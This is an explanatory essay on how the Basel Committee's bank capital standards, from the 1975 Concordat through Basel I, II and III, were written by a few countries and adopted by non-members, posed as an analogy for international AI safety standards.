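# How bank capital standards written by a small group of countries spread worldwide, and whether AI safety standards could do the same

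## How the Basel Committee began among the G10 central banks

The central banks of the Group of Ten (G10), a group of rich market economies, founded the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974. The committee, made up of central banks and bank supervisors, writes international standards for bank regulation. Its best-known rules set the minimum capital a bank must hold. The committee cannot force any country to apply its rules, but more than a hundred countries that had no part in writing its first capital standard, agreed in 1988, later adopted it. This history is relevant to AI governance because the companies that develop the most capable AI models are based in very few countries, currently mainly the United States and China. If those countries agreed on common safety standards, other countries might adopt them as they did the bank rules, though they might not.

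### Capital, and how one bank's failure reaches others

A bank funds its loans mostly with money borrowed from depositors and other banks. The rest of its funding, mainly shareholders' money, is its capital. A bank with loans of 100 might have funded them with 92 of deposits and other debt and 8 of capital. If borrowers fail to repay 5, the shareholders bear the loss and the bank can still repay everyone it owes. If they fail to repay 10, the capital is gone and the bank is insolvent, because it owes 2 more than its remaining loans are worth. A solvent bank can also fail for lack of liquidity, when depositors want cash and the bank has put their money into long-term loans. Before the 1970s officials worried more about liquidity than about capital, according to the economist Charles Goodhart in *Central Bank Evolution*, and each country had its own definition of capital.

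These differences did little harm while banks operated mostly within their own countries. Because of exchange controls after the Second World War, French banks did nearly all the banking in France, and German banks did nearly all of it in Germany. Goodhart finds few bank failures and no banking crises between 1945 and the 1970s. In Britain, one Bank of England official and a handful of juniors did the little supervision there was.

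The euro-dollar market ended this separation. Banks outside the United States, especially in London, took deposits and made loans in dollars. Some of the early money came from institutions in Communist countries, which feared that Washington might block dollars held in American banks. When the oil price quadrupled after October 1973, the oil exporters put much of their new income into this market. Much of the business went through the London offices of foreign banks. A bank with an office abroad has a home supervisor in the country of its head office and a host supervisor in the other country, but nobody had settled which of them was responsible for what.

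Banks had also come to depend on one another. George Blunden, a senior Bank of England official, described the change in *International co-operation in banking supervision* (1977). A banker short of funds for an attractive loan now borrowed from other banks instead of turning the customer away. If one bank defaulted, its lenders lost money, and their depositors could suffer even if they had never dealt with the failed bank. By the 1970s many of these debts crossed borders.

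### The failures of 1974

Bankhaus Herstatt, only the thirty-fifth largest bank in Germany, lost heavily on foreign exchange trading, and the German supervisor withdrew its licence on 26 June 1974. Norman (2015), in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt*, explains that banks in Germany had closed for the day by then, but New York was still open. Several banks had already paid Herstatt Deutschmarks in exchange for dollars due in New York, and the dollars never came. If a bank's trading partner fails before either side has paid, the bank loses only the change in price since the trade was agreed, but these banks stood to lose the whole sum. Bankers went on to call this danger Herstatt risk. American Banker (2011) put the losses at some $620 million, for banks from New York to Singapore.

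The trouble then spread to banks that had no claim on Herstatt. Chase Manhattan, which acted for Herstatt in New York, stopped all payments into the city's interbank clearing system. The system then ground to a halt, according to a Citibank witness in *Dumb Networks and Smart Capital*. New York banks withheld payments until they had received what they were owed. With so many banks waiting for each other, clearing nearly froze, and for two or three days in a row it went on until one in the morning. On 1 July the New York Clearing House allowed banks to recall a payment until the morning of the next business day. Payments moved again, but recipients could not be sure of keeping the dollars overnight.

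Norman reports that banks used the right of recall only two or three times a day, and only against small banks. But the possibility of recall did a good deal of harm in London. Schroders, a merchant bank, told the Bank of England that raising six-month deposits now took half a day instead of five minutes. Charterhouse Japhet, another merchant bank, could not get currency quotations in Switzerland. The chairmen of the London clearing banks and of the Dutch bankers' association telexed New York to protest.

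Franklin National Bank of New York was also in trouble over currency trading in the same months. It learned in May 1974 that unauthorised trading had cost it some $39 million, and five weeks later it reported losses of $63.6 million for January to May, according to *Time*'s *Franklin National Fizzles Out*. Depositors became alarmed, and the Federal Reserve provided support. The Federal Reserve (1974) told the heads of its regional banks in a confidential memorandum of 25 September about a plan to buy Franklin's whole foreign exchange position to protect confidence in the currency markets. Franklin collapsed on 8 October (Frizell, 2014).

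The Israel-British Bank, an Israeli bank with a subsidiary in London, also failed in 1974. It had used a Swiss bank to hide part of its business. The failure was smaller, but it raised the most awkward question for supervisors, which was whose job it had been to notice. *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution* (Drach, 2018) traces the committee's first debates about home and host supervisors to this case.

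### A committee without legal powers

The governors of the G10 central banks met regularly in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks. Before their meeting of 9 September 1974, the French finance minister had given the press the impression that they were about to announce measures to monitor and support the euro-markets. They had planned nothing so definite, and Goodhart describes them as under intense pressure to make some statement. In their communiqué, they promised more exchange of information and, where appropriate, tighter rules on foreign exchange positions. They said only that means were available for emergency lending. Blunden later gave a firmer account, saying the governors had agreed that each central bank had a duty to support its own banks' euro-currency business. Under either account, a central bank that might have to rescue a bank's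 London office had good reason to want that office supervised.

At the end of 1974 the governors set up the Committee on Banking Regulations and Supervisory Practices, which later took its present name. Blunden chaired its first meeting on 6 and 7 February 1975. According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, it has met three or four times a year since.

Twelve countries took part in the new committee. Ten were the G10 members listed in the BIS's *History*: the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden. The other two were Switzerland, an associated member of the G10, and Luxembourg. The European Community already had its own group of supervisors, the Groupe de Contact, but Blunden thought the Community was the wrong unit for the purpose. The twelve came closer to covering the countries where the main international markets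 and banks were. Large emerging economies did not get seats until 2009.

No treaty created the committee. Each country was to send two delegates. About half the delegates came from banking supervision and half from central banks' foreign exchange departments. Drach observes that they had real authority at home but sat in Basel as experts who reported to the governors. The BIS provided a small secretariat, which now consists of staff on loan from member institutions. Members worked by consensus. In 1984, when the governors wanted faster progress on capital, the chairman, by then Peter Cooke, gained the right to make recommendations that some members might not support.

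Such a body produces soft law, meaning agreed rules that do not legally bind a state until it writes them into its own law. *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes a founding formula that the committee's conclusions "were never intended to" have legal force. According to Goodhart (2011), in *Global Macroeconomic and Financial Supervision*, members also thought they could not set penalties for banks that broke the rules, because they regarded punishment as a matter for national law.

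Drach's archival evidence suggests how rules without legal force could still be useful. In December 1975 Blunden told the members that any of them could legitimately cite the committee's decisions to strengthen his position with his own country's banks. In 1978 a Swedish delegate who could not persuade his colleagues at home to accept a new supervisory method asked for a report to the governors supporting it, to give the idea more weight. Supervisors who already wanted to act could use the committee's authority in this way, but the committee had much less influence over those who preferred to do nothing.

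Goodhart's history stresses the need for lines of communication between national authorities, and Drach reads the record of the first meeting as showing that the members wanted to learn from each other and share information. They had not come to set common rules. Blunden thought it would be foolish to impose one system on both Britain, which had fewer than ten large deposit banks, and the United States, which had 14,000 banks, each operating only within one state or a smaller area. He also could not imagine any government making the political commitment needed to give an international supervisor authority over national ones.

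The governors had asked for a way to get earlier warning of trouble in banks. The committee soon dropped the idea of an international reporting system, which would have duplicated national ones and broken the law in many member countries, and relied on conversation instead. Much of what a supervisor knows about a troubled bank is rumour or confidential, and Blunden argued that people share such information more easily when they know each other well and trust the listener to treat it as unconfirmed.

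The committee was kept small mainly to make compromise easier. In *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision*, a history of the early years based on the committee's archives and interviews with participants, Goodhart describes "a conscious aim" to create the atmosphere of a club, in which members could reach compromises. The chairman gave dinners, and the committee sometimes met outside Basel. It was also a club in the sense that a small group of states wrote common rules without inviting all the states those rules might come to affect.

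Blunden cited the 1976 collapse of a small group of banks around the Banque pour l'Amérique du Sud as evidence that the method worked. Supervisors in four countries handled the collapse together, with little effect on the markets. But Blunden was the committee's chairman when he gave this example, and the collapse of a small group of banks was a mild test. The committee did not prevent the much larger international debt crisis of 1982.

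### The Concordat of 1975 and its revision

In May 1975, Huib Muller of the Dutch central bank drafted an answer to the question raised by the Israel-British Bank case. The committee reworked his draft into a report to the governors dated 26 September 1975, later known as the Concordat. Drach finds that the wording was deliberately vague because precision would have required long negotiations. The text stayed confidential for years. Drach dates its publication to 1979, but a note beside the reprint in Ente Luigi Einaudi's *International Banking* (1981) gives March 1981.

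The basic aim was that no foreign banking establishment should escape supervision. Which supervisor was responsible depended on the establishment's legal form and the kind of problem.

A branch is part of the bank itself, so if the branch is insolvent, the bank is too. The home supervisor is therefore responsible for the branch's solvency. The host supervisor has primary responsibility for its liquidity, which depends on local markets and rules that only a local authority can watch from day to day. The home supervisor still has an interest in the branch's liquidity, because a branch that runs short of cash will turn to head office.

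A subsidiary is a company controlled by a foreign bank but legally separate from it under the host country's law. The Concordat gave the host supervisor primary responsibility for both its solvency and its liquidity. The home supervisor still had to consider the parent bank's "moral" commitment, because other banks would expect the parent to pay even if the law might let it abandon a failing subsidiary. The Concordat also made the host supervisor responsible for joint ventures, in which several banks share control of a company, since no single home supervisor could take on that role.

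The Concordat called on governments to let supervisors share banks' reports with each other and inspect the foreign offices of their own banks. Host countries that would not admit foreign inspectors were to consider doing the inspections for them. Bank secrecy laws often forbade all of this, and many members wanted those laws changed.

One weakness was the treatment of subsidiaries. Suppose a bank has 8 of capital against loans of 100, and its subsidiary in a lightly regulated country lends another 100 with almost no capital of its own. The home supervisor, looking only at the parent, sees a sound bank, although the same 8 may have to cover losses on 200. The remedy was consolidated supervision, which means judging a bank on its worldwide business, including subsidiaries. Another Dutch official, Hugo Coljé, brought the idea to the committee in 1977, and the governors endorsed it in December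 1978. Drach reports that Swiss banks resisted because several of them were short of capital when measured this way. Germany had no law that allowed consolidated supervision, so from 1979 its authorities relied instead on a gentlemen's agreement with the banks.

The Basel Committee fully revised the Concordat after the collapse of the Italian bank Banco Ambrosiano and the Latin American debt crisis. The replacement, *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (May 1983), incorporated consolidated supervision. The largest change concerned the solvency of subsidiaries.

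| Establishment abroad | Solvency, 1975 | Solvency, 1983 | Liquidity, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch | Home | Mainly home; host monitors general soundness | Host first, home also concerned |
| Subsidiary | Mainly host | Host and home jointly | Mainly host |
| Joint venture | Mainly host | Mainly host; jointly with home in some cases, as when one bank dominates | Mainly host |

The new text was still soft law, "recommended guidelines of best practices" that members undertook to work towards as their means allowed. It expressly left out which central bank should lend to a foreign office in an emergency. Under these guidelines, a home supervisor that found a host country's supervision inadequate should extend its own or discourage its bank from staying there. A host that found the home supervision of a foreign bank inadequate should discourage the bank's operations or, where it had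 the power, forbid them. The committee could not bind non-member countries, but its members now had agreed grounds for turning away those countries' banks.

The revision did not settle which country counted as a bank's home. The Bank of Credit and Commerce International, whose structure helped it avoid effective supervision, exploited that gap until the scandal broke in 1991. In July 1992, the committee responded by restating parts of the Concordat as *Minimum standards for the supervision of international banking groups*, and it invited supervisors in other countries to endorse the standards.

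## How the members agreed a common capital standard in 1988

In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not pay its foreign debts, and other Latin American governments soon followed. The banks that had lent to them, many of them American, had little capital to absorb the losses. According to the BIS, committee members worried that the capital ratios of the main international banks were falling just as the risks were growing. They resolved to stop the decline and to measure capital in more similar ways, despite Blunden's earlier doubts about common rules.

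### Congress, and competition from Japan

In 1983 the United States Congress passed the International Lending Supervision Act, which required American regulators to make banks hold adequate capital. It also required the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to urge other governments to strengthen their own banks. American bankers argued that if they alone had to hold more capital, they would lose business to foreign banks, especially Japanese ones.

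The complaint rests on how a bank's capital affects what it must charge for a loan. Suppose shareholders expect a yearly profit of 12% on the capital they provide. A bank that holds 6 of capital against a loan of 100 must then make a profit of 0.72 on the loan. A bank that holds only 3 needs 0.36, so it can lend more cheaply. *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation* (Tamura 2005), a thesis on Japan's part in the accord, reports that in March 1987 the capital of Japan's thirteen city banks, the large commercial banks, was between 2.6% and 3.6% of their assets, with capital narrowly defined. Japanese banks' share of international bank assets rose from 5% in 1980 to 23% in 1984 and 38% in 1988. They also held about a quarter of the banking market in California.

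Thin capital was probably only part of the reason. Japan had a large trade surplus, low interest rates and a strengthening currency, and Tamura doubts that its banks set their prices by return on capital at all. Whether the banks looked weak or strong also depended on how capital was defined. They owned shares, bought long before, that were worth far more than the accounts showed. Under a second Japanese measure, which counted 70% of these hidden gains as capital, the same thirteen banks had ratios of 8.7% to 11.3%.

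### The US–UK agreement of January 1987

In 1984 Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, pressed his counterparts in Basel for a common minimum capital standard. They greeted his remarks "with a yawn", in a phrase Tamura quotes.

The members could not agree on what capital was. In 1983 the committee had sorted everything any member counted as capital into five tiers. All twelve accepted the first, shareholders' money and published reserves. Nine did not count undisclosed reserves, and five did not count gains from revaluing assets. Germany, Italy and Japan did not count subordinated debt, which a bank repays only after its other creditors. Only Germany excluded general provisions, the sums a bank sets aside for losses it has not yet identified. The tiers let supervisors compare banks under a wide or a narrow definition of capital, but did not require any country to change its rules.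 By October 1986 the members broadly agreed on the ingredients of capital and on weighting assets by risk, but they still had no minimum.

In January 1986, American regulators published their own risk-weighted scheme, and their banks protested that it would handicap them. So the regulators looked for a partner to work with outside the committee and found the Bank of England. The Bank was willing because it was deregulating London's securities markets that year and wanted a way to measure new kinds of business. It also disliked a standard being developed in the European Community, and the City, too, was worried about Japanese competition. Brian Quinn of the Bank and William Taylor of the Federal Reserve began negotiating in the autumn of 1986.

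British and American regulators had a text within about three months. The Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) got round the problem of defining capital by counting some items without limit and others only up to a ceiling. Ordinary shares and retained profits were among the unlimited items. Certain preferred shares and perpetual debt could count only up to half the total of the unlimited items. The regulators sorted assets into five risk classes and promised a common minimum capital ratio for all banks in both countries, but did not yet set the figure.

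The Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), the notice that announced the agreement on 8 January, expressed the hope that other countries, "notably Japan", could follow. It contained no threat, but Japanese bankers feared that the two governments would shut them out of New York and London if Japan did not join. Tamura reports that they thought exclusion would be a disaster for their international business. Until January 1987 a deadlock in Basel had left Japanese banks free to carry on as they were, but it would now leave them facing a joint rule in the two cities where they most needed to do business.

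### The bargain over hidden gains

The committee took up the US–UK text in April 1987. The Japanese delegates objected that it left out their banks' hidden gains. The Americans and British replied that share prices were too volatile for those gains to count as capital, and the Germans opposed any broader definition of capital.

In June Taylor took a delegation to Tokyo. His hosts had calculated capital ratios for large banks under the US–UK formula. British banks had the highest ratios, followed by American and then Japanese banks. The hosts compared these results with credit ratings from the American agency Moody's, which gave nine Japanese banks its top grade and rated BankAmerica just below investment grade. A formula that ranked banks so differently from the market was hard to defend, and the Americans indicated that part of the hidden gains could count as capital. At a meeting in Brussels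 the same month, Japan accepted the plan in principle and the committee agreed on two tiers of capital, with hidden gains allowed in the second.

The members still had to decide how much of the gains to count. Japan had asked for 70%. By August a soaring stock market had made its bankers more relaxed, and their association said, "We can't accept zero, but we are flexible". On 13 September the American, British and Japanese regulators met in London and set the figure at 45%, roughly the proportion of the gain a Japanese bank would keep after tax if it sold the shares. A bank that had bought shares for 10 and could now sell them for 50 had a hidden gain of 40, and could count 18 of it as second-tier capital.

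The committee set the minimum last. Peter Cooke, its chairman, later said that they had set 8% "by the seat of the pants". The figure was close to what the better-capitalised banks already held, and the Japanese, who had expected between 7% and 9%, did not object. The committee published a draft in December 1987 and the final accord, later known as Basel I, in July 1988. Like the Concordat, the accord was not legally binding. Banks in member countries had until the end of 1990 to reach 7.25% and until the end of 1992 to reach 8%.

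### Why they agreed

There are three competing explanations for these events. The political scientist Ethan Kapstein argues that all the supervisors wanted safer banks, but no country wanted to weaken its own banks' position by acting alone. In his account, this common understanding of the problem made a joint rule possible, and American and British leadership brought it about. The committee's technical work supports his account. The US–UK negotiators drew on two years of discussion in Basel, and their ceiling on weaker kinds of capital resembled the committee's tiers. Tamura finds that Japanese regulators came to favour risk weights through the Basel meetings. But the supervisors already shared this concern in 1984, when Volcker's proposal made no progress, so it cannot by itself explain why agreement came in 1987.

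Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, describe a less friendly process. They argue that American voters wanted banks to bear the cost of the debt crisis, while banks wanted relief from foreign competitors. Politicians could ease both demands with an international rule that raised Japanese banks' costs. In this view, the accord moved income from one country's banks to another's, and Japan agreed only because the United States used the weight of its financial market to rule out doing nothing. The dates fit this view well, since years of talks in Basel had produced no minimum standard, but Japan accepted the main terms within eight months of the US–UK announcement.

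If the accord was meant to take business from Japanese banks, it failed at first. Between 1987 and 1989, Japan's city banks raised about 10 trillion yen of new capital cheaply in a booming stock market. Their total assets grew just as fast. An officer of Dai-ichi Kangyo, then the largest bank in the world, said it would use a high capital ratio as a marketing tool.

Tokyo share prices then collapsed, and the Nikkei index fell from near 39,000 at the end of 1989 to around 19,000 for much of the early 1990s. In July 1991 the investment bank Salomon Brothers estimated that the capital ratios of eleven city banks would average 7.4% with the index at 18,500, and that the average would pass 8% only at about 22,000. The banks had come to depend on the gains that their government had fought to include. The crash, which no negotiator had planned, did most of the damage to Japan's financial power,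 but the accord added to it, because under its rules a fall in share prices left the banks short of capital. Many Japanese writers nonetheless date the decline from the accord.

This record does not refute Oatley and Nabors's claim, which is about what the Americans intended. Tamura's evidence about the Japanese Ministry of Finance is harder to reconcile with their claim. The ministry tried and failed to tighten capital rules when Japan revised its banking law in 1981. In May 1986, before the US–UK talks began, it told banks to hold capital of at least 4% of their assets. All thirteen city banks were below that level in 1987, and the ministry had no power to punish them. During the Basel talks, its officials used foreign pressure to get the higher capital they already wanted, warning bankers that the foreigners might impose very severe terms and urging them to raise capital in time.

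Tamura relied partly on interviews with unnamed officials, who may have wanted to make the ministry look far-sighted. The 1986 guidance is stronger evidence because it predates the pressure. But the ministry did not consistently favor stronger banks, since it also bargained hard to have volatile gains counted as capital.

A third political scientist, David Singer, focuses on such regulators. Legislators blame a regulator when banks fail, and banks blame it when strict rules drive customers away. When both complain strongly at once, no national rule will satisfy everyone, so the regulator looks for an international one. The American case between 1983 and 1986 closely matches this account. The Japanese case matches it in part. The ministry worried about its banks' foreign lending and the banks would not obey it, but it was under less pressure from legislators.

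Singer's argument explains why regulators ask for a common rule better than it explains why other countries agree to one. Other countries seem to have agreed mainly because their banks needed access to New York and London. This pressure worked quickly because the committee had already done much of the drafting and because some officials in Japan, the country under most pressure, welcomed it. But Japan was too big a financial power to leave out, so the Americans and British had to compromise and let banks count 45% of their unrealised gains on securities as capital.

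### What the 1988 rule required

The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) reduced a bank's position to a single fraction:

capital ratio = capital ÷ (weight × asset, added up over all assets) ≥ 8%

At least half of the capital had to be core capital, or tier 1, which meant shareholders' equity and published reserves. The rest, tier 2, could include hidden gains, general provisions and subordinated debt, though each country could leave any of these out. One member, which the committee did not name, thought that only core capital should count and promised to keep arguing for this. It was probably West Germany, which had excluded all the other elements in 1983.

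The weights were 0%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100%. The table below shows a bank with assets of 400, split evenly among four common types. "OECD" stands for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich market economies.

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Weighted amount | Capital required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD government bonds | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Claims on OECD banks | 100 | 20% | 20 | 1.6 |
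| Home mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 | 4 |
| Loans to companies | 100 | 100% | 100 | 8 |
| Total | 400 | | 170 | 13.6 |

The bank needs 13.6 of capital, of which at least 6.8 must be core. It would need 32 if it lent all 400 to companies, and none if it put all 400 into OECD government bonds.

The committee also required capital for promises that do not appear among a bank's assets, which older American rules had ignored. A bank that guarantees a company's debt of 100 bears the same risk as if it had made the loan, so the guarantee counted in full and required 8 of capital. An undrawn credit line of the same size counted for half and required 4 if it lasted more than a year. A line of up to a year required nothing, so a bank could avoid the requirement by promising credit for 364 days at a time.

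The rule's crudest feature was that it required the same capital for loans to all companies. A bank needed 8 of capital for a loan of 100, whether the borrower was a sound manufacturer or a firm close to bankruptcy. Weaker firms would pay more interest, so a bank that wanted to earn more on its capital had a reason to choose riskier borrowers within the 100% class, which would not change its reported ratio. The Bank of England and Federal Reserve had admitted in 1987 that their own weights did not separate commercial loans by quality, and had left the matter to bank examiners. The accord also required no capital against losses from changes in interest rates, though the committee said it was working on that.

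Another gap concerned banks that owned each other's shares. If two banks each issue new shares worth 5 and buy the other's, both report 5 more capital, but neither has any new money to absorb losses. The committee disapproved of such swaps when they served only to inflate capital, but it let each country decide whether banks had to deduct ordinary holdings of other banks' shares from their capital. Such holdings were common in Japan, and American banks had them too. Japan required a deduction only where banks had deliberately arranged the holdings to boost their capital, and in practice it interpreted "deliberately" as favorably to the banks as it could.

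The weights also favoured borrowers in the OECD, to which all the committee's members belonged. A dollar loan to the government of Turkey, an OECD member, needed no capital, while the same loan to the government of South Korea, which did not join until 1996, needed 8%. A two-year loan of 100 to a bank needed capital of 1.6 if the bank was in the OECD and 8 if it was not. The committee made two exceptions. Loans of up to a year to any bank carried the same 20% weight as loans to OECD banks, so the rules did not disturb the short-term market between banks. Loans to any government in its own currency needed no capital, provided the lender had raised the money in that currency.

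In the 1987 draft the committee had offered a choice between treating all foreign countries alike and naming a group of safe ones. Banking associations in the G10 overwhelmingly preferred the group, arguing that the risk of a country running out of foreign currency differed greatly between rich and poor borrowers. Members of the European Community had also committed themselves to treating claims on one another like domestic ones. Under a simple split between domestic and foreign claims, a French bank could therefore have counted German bonds as domestic while an American bank could not. In a July 1988 note, *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence*, the Basel Committee's members conceded that the line they had drawn around the safe group was "arbitrary". They had invited comments from supervisors elsewhere, but the countries outside the group had no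 seat on the committee.

### Basel II and Basel III

The committee spent much of the next three decades repairing these faults. In 1996 it added a capital requirement for losses on the securities, currencies and commodities that banks trade, and for the first time let banks use their own statistical models to calculate a requirement. Basel II, published in 2004, extended the idea to lending. A large bank could now base its capital requirement on its own estimates of how likely a company was to default and how much the bank would lose. Banks without approved models could use the grades of credit rating agencies. For these banks, a loan of 100 to a company in the top grades required 1.6 of capital, and one to a company in the lowest grades required 12. Ratings also replaced OECD membership as the main test for loans to governments. Basel II added two further parts, or "pillars". Supervisors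 were to review each bank's own assessment of its capital needs, and banks had to publish more about their risks.

Basel II replaced the uniform weight on company loans but created a new conflict of interest. A bank that estimates lower risks needs less capital, so it has an incentive to underestimate them. Andrew Walter of the London School of Economics, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, called the system "essentially outsourcing the risk-weighing process to the banking sector itself". The financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 then showed how little capital some banks had behind their reported ratios. The committee's own studies found worrying differences in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets. The writer Marc Levinson argues that the capital rules helped cause the crisis, because banks could avoid the capital requirement on loans by packaging them into securities and selling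 them.

With Basel III, agreed in 2010, the committee raised the minimum for common equity, the highest-quality form of capital, from 2% to 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. It added a buffer of 2.5%, and a bank that draws on the buffer must restrict payments such as dividends. Under a new leverage ratio, which does not use risk weights, a bank's tier 1 capital must be at least 3% of its total exposures. The bank in the table would need 12 of tier 1 capital, compared with 6.8 of core capital under Basel I, and would still need 12 if it held only government bonds. The committee also set its first international liquidity ratios, one of which requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive thirty days of stress.

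The final part followed in 2017. It limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. The risk-weighted assets calculated with those models may not fall below 72.5% of the figure under the standard method, so if the standard method gives 170, the bank must use at least 123.25. Several members have been late in applying these last reforms.

The 1988 accord filled 28 pages, and a supervisor could check compliance with most of it using a bank's accounts and a calculator. Basel III ran to more than 600 pages, and a country that adopted it in full needed staff who could judge a large bank's statistical models, which is much harder than multiplying loans by five fixed weights.

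## What non-members adopted, on paper and in practice

*The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017) reports that many non-members with international banks were applying the 1988 accord, Basel I, by 1992. The usual figures for Basel I adoption are more than 100 countries by the late 1990s and about 120 by 2005.

Both figures are imprecise. The first is a round number that writers on the accord repeat. Jones and Zeitz took the second from a 2005 paper by Stephanou and Mendoza, and their wording doesn't make clear whether it includes the committee's own members. Neither figure shows how much of the accord each country applied. Celis, Galindo and Rojas-Suárez (2024) point out in *Stylized Facts on the Quality of Banking Regulation in Latin America* that most Latin American countries adopted Basel I with their own risk weights and often with a minimum capital ratio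 above 8%. Firmer evidence came in May 2018, when Hohl, Sison and colleagues surveyed 100 non-members for *The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions* and found that all of them had some version of the risk-weighted capital rules.

### What the surveys counted

The evidence for Basel II and III is better. The Financial Stability Institute, an arm of the BIS that works with supervisors worldwide, began a series of surveys in 2004 that includes *FSI Survey* (2014). Headlines from the early rounds grouped countries that had adopted the standards with those that only planned to. For example, GlobalCapital's *Basel II Implementation ‘Widespread’, FSI Survey Finds* reported that 112 countries had implemented Basel II or planned to, up from 106 in 2008. From 2013 the institute published each authority's answers in full, so outsiders could see which parts of the standards a country had put into its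 rules.

Jones and Zeitz used answers from 100 non-members to count how many components of Basel II and Basel III each had adopted. They split Basel II into ten components. Eight were methods of calculating capital requirements: three for credit risk, two for market risk and three for operational risk (the risk of losses from fraud, error, failed systems or outside events). The other two were the pillars on supervisory review and public disclosure. They split Basel III into eight components, and counted a component as adopted once the country had published a final rule.

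By 2015, 71 of the 100 countries had adopted at least one component of Basel II, and 41 at least one of Basel III. But on average, the 100 countries, including those that had adopted nothing, had only 3.52 of Basel II's ten components and 1.34 of Basel III's eight. Countries that had adopted any of Basel II averaged about five components, and those that had adopted any of Basel III about three. Only 15 countries had eight or more components of Basel II, and five had six or more of Basel III.

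VoxEU's *Basel standards and developing countries* (2018) gives much higher counts from the same survey: 90 of 100 jurisdictions for Basel II and 81 for Basel III. It includes jurisdictions that were still preparing their rules, 19 for Basel II and 40 for Basel III.

| Component of Basel III | What it requires | Adopters among 100 non-members, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of capital | Stricter limits on what counts as capital | 34 |
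| Conservation buffer | An extra 2.5% of common equity | 24 |
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Enough liquid assets for thirty days of stress | 21 |
| Countercyclical buffer | Up to 2.5% more capital during a credit boom | 16 |
| Domestically important banks | Extra capital for banks whose failure would damage the national economy | 15 |
| Leverage ratio | Capital of 3% of exposures, without risk weights | 13 |
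| Counterparty risk | Capital against the default of partners in derivatives and similar trades | 10 |
| Globally important banks | Extra capital for the largest international banks | 1 |

Adoption also varied by region. All 12 jurisdictions surveyed in the Middle East and North Africa had adopted some of Basel II, compared with 13 of 28 in Latin America and the Caribbean.

The survey was voluntary, and nobody outside the responding authorities verified the answers, though Jones and Zeitz cite a spot check of national rules that found them generally accurate. They worry more about which regulators answered, since those that have adopted the standards are more likely to reply. That bias would exaggerate adoption, which makes the low averages more convincing. The West African Monetary Union, which covers eight countries, counts as one jurisdiction, and so does Liechtenstein. Similarly, a simple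 component of the standards counts as much as a very demanding one.

### Why regulators took some parts and left others

Within Basel II, regulators mostly chose methods that use risk weights supplied by the supervisor or a rating agency. Only 19 of the 100 let banks use their own models for any type of risk, and that number had not grown since 2010. Of the 66 that had adopted any of the capital calculations, 59 had rules for credit risk and 57 for operational risk, but only 38 for market risk.

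Jones and Zeitz attribute much of this to the rules' complexity and a shortage of skilled supervisors. For example, if a bank's model estimates that 1% of its business borrowers will default each year, the supervisor has to judge whether 2% would be more realistic, using past data that may cover only a few years, and be prepared to withdraw permission for the model if the bank cannot defend it. In a 2013 survey by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, supervisors in emerging and developing countries said the shortage of skilled staff was their main obstacle to Basel II and III. Ethiopia kept Basel I partly for this reason. Middle-income countries such as Mauritius, Botswana and Namibia had similar difficulties.

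Supervisors gave much the same reasons in 2020 for omitting standards altogether. The World Bank and Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Proportionality in bank regulation and supervision* (2021) draws on 90 usable replies from the 179 jurisdictions asked. Respondents cited complexity, missing preconditions, a lack of skills and the cost to banks, and some said their banks did little business abroad. These answers may be self-serving, since it is easier to blame a complicated rule than a powerful bank. Jones and Zeitz found no statistical link between adoption and the number of supervisors per bank, although the staffing data were poor.

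The lack of credit ratings gave regulators another reason to hold back from Basel II. Under its standard method, a loan to a company with no rating usually needs as much capital as it did under Basel I. Where hardly any companies have ratings, a regulator who switches to Basel II has to approve rating agencies and check how banks use their grades, yet the capital requirements for most company loans don't change. Celis and colleagues describe this problem in Latin America, where most countries chose the standard method or kept Basel I. Missing ratings also make banks' own models harder to check, because supervisors often test a bank's estimates against outside ratings.

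Other parts of the package needed powers or markets that many countries lacked. To use the countercyclical buffer, a supervisor needs the legal authority to raise requirements on banks that are individually sound. It also has to distinguish a dangerous credit boom from healthy growth, which is especially hard in a fast-changing economy. The rules on counterparty risk matter little where banks trade few derivatives. Almost no non-member was home to a globally important bank, so the single adopter in the last row of the table is not evidence that the others resisted.

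The leverage ratio fits this explanation badly. It is the simplest rule in Basel III, yet Hohl and colleagues found it in only 16 of their 100 jurisdictions in 2018. One reason may be that some banks already have to hold more capital than it requires. Hohl and colleagues calculate that the ordinary 8% rule requires capital of 3% of a bank's assets, the leverage ratio's minimum, when those assets have an average risk weight of 37.5%. A bank that lends mainly to unrated companies, at a weight of 100%, must hold far more than that, so its supervisor may see little use for a further minimum.

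The cost of raising new capital seems to have deterred few countries. Many banks in developing countries already held more than the Basel minimum, either because their regulators required it or because their economies were volatile. More than a third of African regulators set minimums above those of Basel II and III. In a 2011 World Bank survey of non-members, only 15% said that Basel II had significantly changed how much capital their banks held. Small and weak banks could still lose from the rules, and Jones and Zeitz expect regulators to exempt such banks if they object.

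### Counts since 2015

In their 2018 survey, Hohl and colleagues found 60 non-members under Basel III, 10 under Basel II and 30 still under Basel I. The 60 cannot be compared directly with the 41 adopters of 2015, because the 2018 survey included 20 European Union countries that the Financial Stability Institute had left out of its earlier surveys. European Union law applies Basel III to both members and non-members of the committee. The 2018 survey also used a stricter definition, counting a jurisdiction under Basel III only if it had the new definition of capital, the new minimum ratios and at least two of the Basel II methods of measuring risk.

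| Region | Basel I | Basel II | Basel III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Americas | 16 | 1 | 6 |
| Asia | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| Europe | 1 | 1 | 31 |
| Middle East | 1 | 1 | 9 |

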